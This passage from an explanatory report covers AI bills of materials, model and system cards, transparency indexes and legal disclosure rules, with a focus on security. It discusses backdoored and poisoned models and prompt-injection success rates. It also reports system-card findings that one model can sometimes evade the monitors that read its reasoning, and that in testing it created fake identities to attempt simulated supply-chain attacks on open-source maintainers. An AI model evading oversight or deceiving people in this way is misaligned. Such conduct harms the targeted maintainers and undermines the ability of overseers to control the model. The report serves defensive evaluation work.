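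The biggest obstacle is secrecy, because many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. The origin of the data will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models. Suppliers also don't know what to include. The memo criticises the G7 list because its elements are optional, so they can't serve as a minimum, and because some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way. A supplier might then have to prepare a different record for each customer, or spend money collecting facts that do little to reduce risk.

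Suppliers still have reasons to produce AIBOMs. Those that keep good records can answer customers' questions more cheaply and find out sooner whether a newly discovered problem affects their products. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally, possibly because it expects the government to require them.

They propose starting with a modest contractual obligation for suppliers to keep an inventory of their models, datasets and software, and to use it to answer questions about new risks. A European customer worried about privacy could then ask for an assurance about where the data came from without seeing the full list. Meanwhile, a group of suppliers, customers and researchers would agree on the contents of a standard AIBOM, which governments could later require.

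An AI bill of materials could establish the easier facts, such as names, versions, hashes and licences. It is less convincing for secret training data, because the customer would have to trust the supplier's answer. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that outside certification and the law on false claims could discourage lying. Neither would help if the supplier doesn't know what was in the data.

### An aid to recall or another source of false confidence

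Supporters of AIBOMs value them mostly for their use after someone discovers a problem. Friedman and Leiserson expect the records to speed up the response to new information, but not to make customers much safer by themselves. The faster response is a strong argument for AIBOMs. If a company runs 200 models and learns that one base model has a backdoor, good records would let it find every derived model in minutes. Without them, the company would have to ask each team which base models it had used, and some of the people who knew might have left.

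Records also help investigators, but only if they cover the right events. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a list of components doesn't show which session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it. If the shop's assistant started giving bad advice, the AIBOM could show that the adapter had changed since the last good version, but investigators would need other logs to find out who changed it and why.

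The opposing worry is that a signed document that looks complete will reassure people about risks it doesn't address. Nathanson and colleagues concluded something similar from their own pilots, where greater transparency didn't lead to measurable confidence in security. A purchasing department might require an AIBOM before buying, then skip the tests of the model's behaviour once it receives one. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. The worry seems reasonable given the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, in which a setting called "safe mode" made most respondents stop mentioning malicious code.

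Both arguments can be right because they concern different times. Before anyone has found the backdoor, a company with perfect records is just as exposed as one with none. Once someone finds it, the company with records can remove the model much sooner. The benefit therefore depends on somebody testing models and publishing what they find. A company that funded its AIBOMs by cutting its testing budget would lose more than it gained.

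If the shop writes its conclusions next to the record, a manager is less likely to mistake the record for a test. For the model in the example, it would write that the running file matches the approved one, that the publisher withholds the base model's training data, and that the record provides no evidence about backdoors.

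## What model cards and system cards disclose

The shop's bill of materials contains no evidence about how its model behaves. A buyer would normally look for that in the model card, where a developer describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, mainly in response to unfair errors. Commercial face recognition had worked badly for darker-skinned women, a failure that an average accuracy score can hide.

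"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card of one or two pages that gives separate results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older men. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper's example card for a smile detector lists finding photos of smiling people as an intended use and judging emotions as an unsuitable one.

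None of the model card's nine sections is about security, so the card has no set place to record whether anyone tried to attack the model or who could have altered its training data. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) finds the same gap in later documentation standards and proposes adding a security section. Not every developer would know what to put in it. In interviews Appel cites, almost two thirds of machine learning practitioners rated security as important, but 24% had not heard of any of four common types of attack, including data poisoning.

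### What a system card adds

A model card covers only the model, while many risks depend on the product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea of a system card, which covers both. Large developers now publish very long system cards, such as Anthropic's 212-page card for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains much of what a security team would look for.

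| Subject | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Refusal rates against a fixed set of attacks, and results against attackers who adapt, by number of attempts |
| Prompt injection | The model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% |
| Misuse | Results on difficult requests, and a finding that the model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems |
| Known failures | The model can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning |
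| Training data | One sentence: the data was diverse, and OpenAI filtered it, partly to reduce personal information |
| Corrections | A dated change log |

The prompt injection figures are a real improvement. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once at the old rate and a 19% chance at the new one. With 1,000 tries, the chance at the new rate would still be 88%. OpenAI measured these rates with its own automated attacker and trains the model against the same kind of attacker, so an unfamiliar one might do better. For jailbreaks, OpenAI guarded against this by taking half of the fixed attacks from an attacker it had not used in training.

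OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is fairly open about bad news. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the card describes independent tests in which the model created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers. The launch announcement left these findings out, so someone deciding whether to let the model work on public code would have needed to read the card.

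The sentence about training data is almost useless to a security team because it doesn't identify any sources. A customer who learned that attackers had poisoned a particular website couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI had trained on that site.

### Figures that depend on the conditions

A single attack success rate can mislead, as the card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If attempts had been independent, an attacker would have reached 79% after about eight. A company that read only the coding result would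 underestimate the risk of letting the model operate its staff's computers.

The reasoning settings used in testing matter too. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 documentation, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and capability tests at the highest. Both choices are reasonable, but customers who use the highest setting get safety results for settings they don't use.

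Some fixes apply only to the developer's own product. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports problems in some areas of child safety and says it largely dealt with them by changing the instructions the model receives on claude.ai. A company that builds its own application on the model writes its own instructions, so it presumably doesn't get this fix unless it adds similar ones.

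Other developers publish much less. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) describes a search for the cards of 14 widely used image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Of the systems with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. The researchers caution that a developer may have safeguards it hasn't documented.

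### How complete the cards are

Most models come from much smaller developers. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only about 43% of models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. The researchers detected sections by keyword, so these figures show only that a section existed.

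Researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models. People may just have found the models easier to use, but the result suggests that a card can attract users before anyone has independently checked it.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models had a card by 2025. The median card was 238 words long, which leaves little room for test results.

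Estimates of how many cards cover safety vary widely. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a figure of about 65% for safety evaluation in a sample of 100 cards. But only 10% of the AI bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated had a safety risk assessment. The three studies sampled different models and checked for different things, so their figures don't contradict each other. The first two figures are closer to what someone choosing a popular model would find.

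The higher figures also overstate what the cards disclose. Chae and colleagues found terms related to information security in 288 of the 500 cards, but a keyword search doesn't distinguish a test result from a general warning. They criticize many cards for warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or what failures they saw. Developers also rarely disclose whether another model wrote some of the training data, which a buyer would need to know to judge the risk of subliminal learning. The amount of safety documentation depended mostly on the developer and was almost unrelated to the model's popularity.

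### Checking cards against models

Few audits compare a card's claims with the model itself. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) did so for 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, the kind of task the travel company used DistilBERT for. Four people reviewed each card by hand and found that 96% of the cards had no information about bias, risks or limitations, and about 60% reported no performance score.

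The researchers then tested the models on three standard datasets. About 88% of those with a reported score did worse than their cards indicated, and Kadasi and colleagues conclude that the developers overstated their models' performance. The evidence doesn't quite support that. Hardly any of the cards identified the test data, so the researchers had to use other data from similar fields, and models often score lower on unfamiliar data. On 1,000 comments from Reddit, for example, the average score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average in the cards was 0.74. The travel company should expect a similar drop if its reviews differ from the developer's test data, even if the developer was honest.

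Kadasi and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, but none of these audits tested a card's security claims on the model. Buyers can seldom learn from a card whether someone else has checked those claims. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ten cards with published guidelines and found no information about certification in any of them.

### Scoring the developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose, in cards or elsewhere. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

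The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in transparency. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. Companies had often revealed new information in reports they prepared themselves, and seven prepared their own in 2025, compared with 14 the year before. Some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but did not in 2025.

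Companies generally published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. A company had to release its code and prompts to earn the point for reproducibility. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

The index gives points for disclosing information, whether favorable or unfavorable, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its models are safer than other companies' models. A low score may also partly reflect how hard the information is to find. For six companies, the researchers searched both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found information that the people had missed on 13 of the 100 questions, and the people found information that the agent had missed on eight. A purchasing department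 will probably overlook as much as these specialists did.

### What the law requires

Much of this disclosure has been voluntary. In SB 53, passed in 2025, California legislators found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act places some duties on all providers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

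These rules produce public documents in some cases and confidential ones in others.

| Duty | Who receives the information |
|---|---|
| EU: summary of the content used for training | The public |
| EU: technical documentation | Regulators on request, with a separate version for companies that build on the model |
| EU code: safety framework and a risk report for each model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
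| EU: reports of serious incidents | Regulators |
| SB 53: safety framework of a large developer | The public |
| SB 53: transparency report for each new frontier model | The public |
| SB 53: reports of critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53: a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models | The same office |

A developer can include the transparency report required by SB 53 in a system card, so for the largest models the card is now partly a legal document. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers somewhat more reason to trust the card's statements on that subject. It lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

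For someone defending a system, incident reports would often be the most useful of these documents. Bieringer and colleagues note that under the EU's code, providers would have to report which models an incident affected and its root causes. But unlike CVE entries, which are public, those reports go to regulators. Risks from models that a developer uses only internally are also largely hidden from the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes what developers could reveal about them, but raises the concern that companies might treat its list as a maximum.

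Both laws focus on extreme harms, such as help with making weapons. Neither specifically requires a developer to publish a prompt injection rate, and the shop's small fine-tuned model would fall far below both computing thresholds.

### Can a card replace the old checks?

Model cards and system cards describe behaviour more directly than anything else in common use. A company can learn from a card, but not from a CVE scan, that an assistant is easier to attack when it operates a graphical interface. Failures that developers admit are generally credible, because developers have little reason to make them up.

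A card that doesn't mention a problem is much weaker evidence than one that does. If an outsider has poisoned the training data without the developer noticing, the card will be the same as if the data were clean. If the developer planted a backdoor, it is very unlikely to disclose it. In both cases, reading the card won't reveal the problem. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon.

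A card also describes one particular version of a model. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier for abusive comments. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay", but the fifth did much better. The shop has fine-tuned, merged and compressed its model, so the original publisher's results may no longer apply. The compressed file the shop runs has no card unless the shop has written one.

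Customers can rarely verify the figures in these cards. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect it in production. A customer's requests normally go through those classifiers, so the customer can't repeat the test. Outsiders can run any test on a model with open weights, but few companies have the time or skill.

Mitchell and colleagues recommended combining model cards with outside audits and adversarial testing, and this is now happening to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic both include results from Gray Swan in their cards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) independently compares developers' safeguards, and found that several leading models did not meet even a minimal standard for blocking widely available jailbreaks. Independent comparisons are more convincing than results in a card because the developer can't choose which results to publish.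 *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes linking published scores to records of the individual test runs, including the prompts and settings, which would let readers check more of the figures.

Dated updates also help. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the card's results on a health benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly. It had also clarified that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. But a company that copied the original health figures into a purchasing report on the first day would still have the wrong ones unless someone rechecked the card. A vulnerability scanner can check for new CVE entries every night, but a person usually has to read a long card to find a correction in the middle of it.

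The shop can still learn a lot from its base model's card. It can list each figure it relies on, with the model version, settings, safeguards and date, and mark those whose test conditions differ from its own assistant's setup. It should run those tests first on the compressed model, with its own instructions and tools in place.
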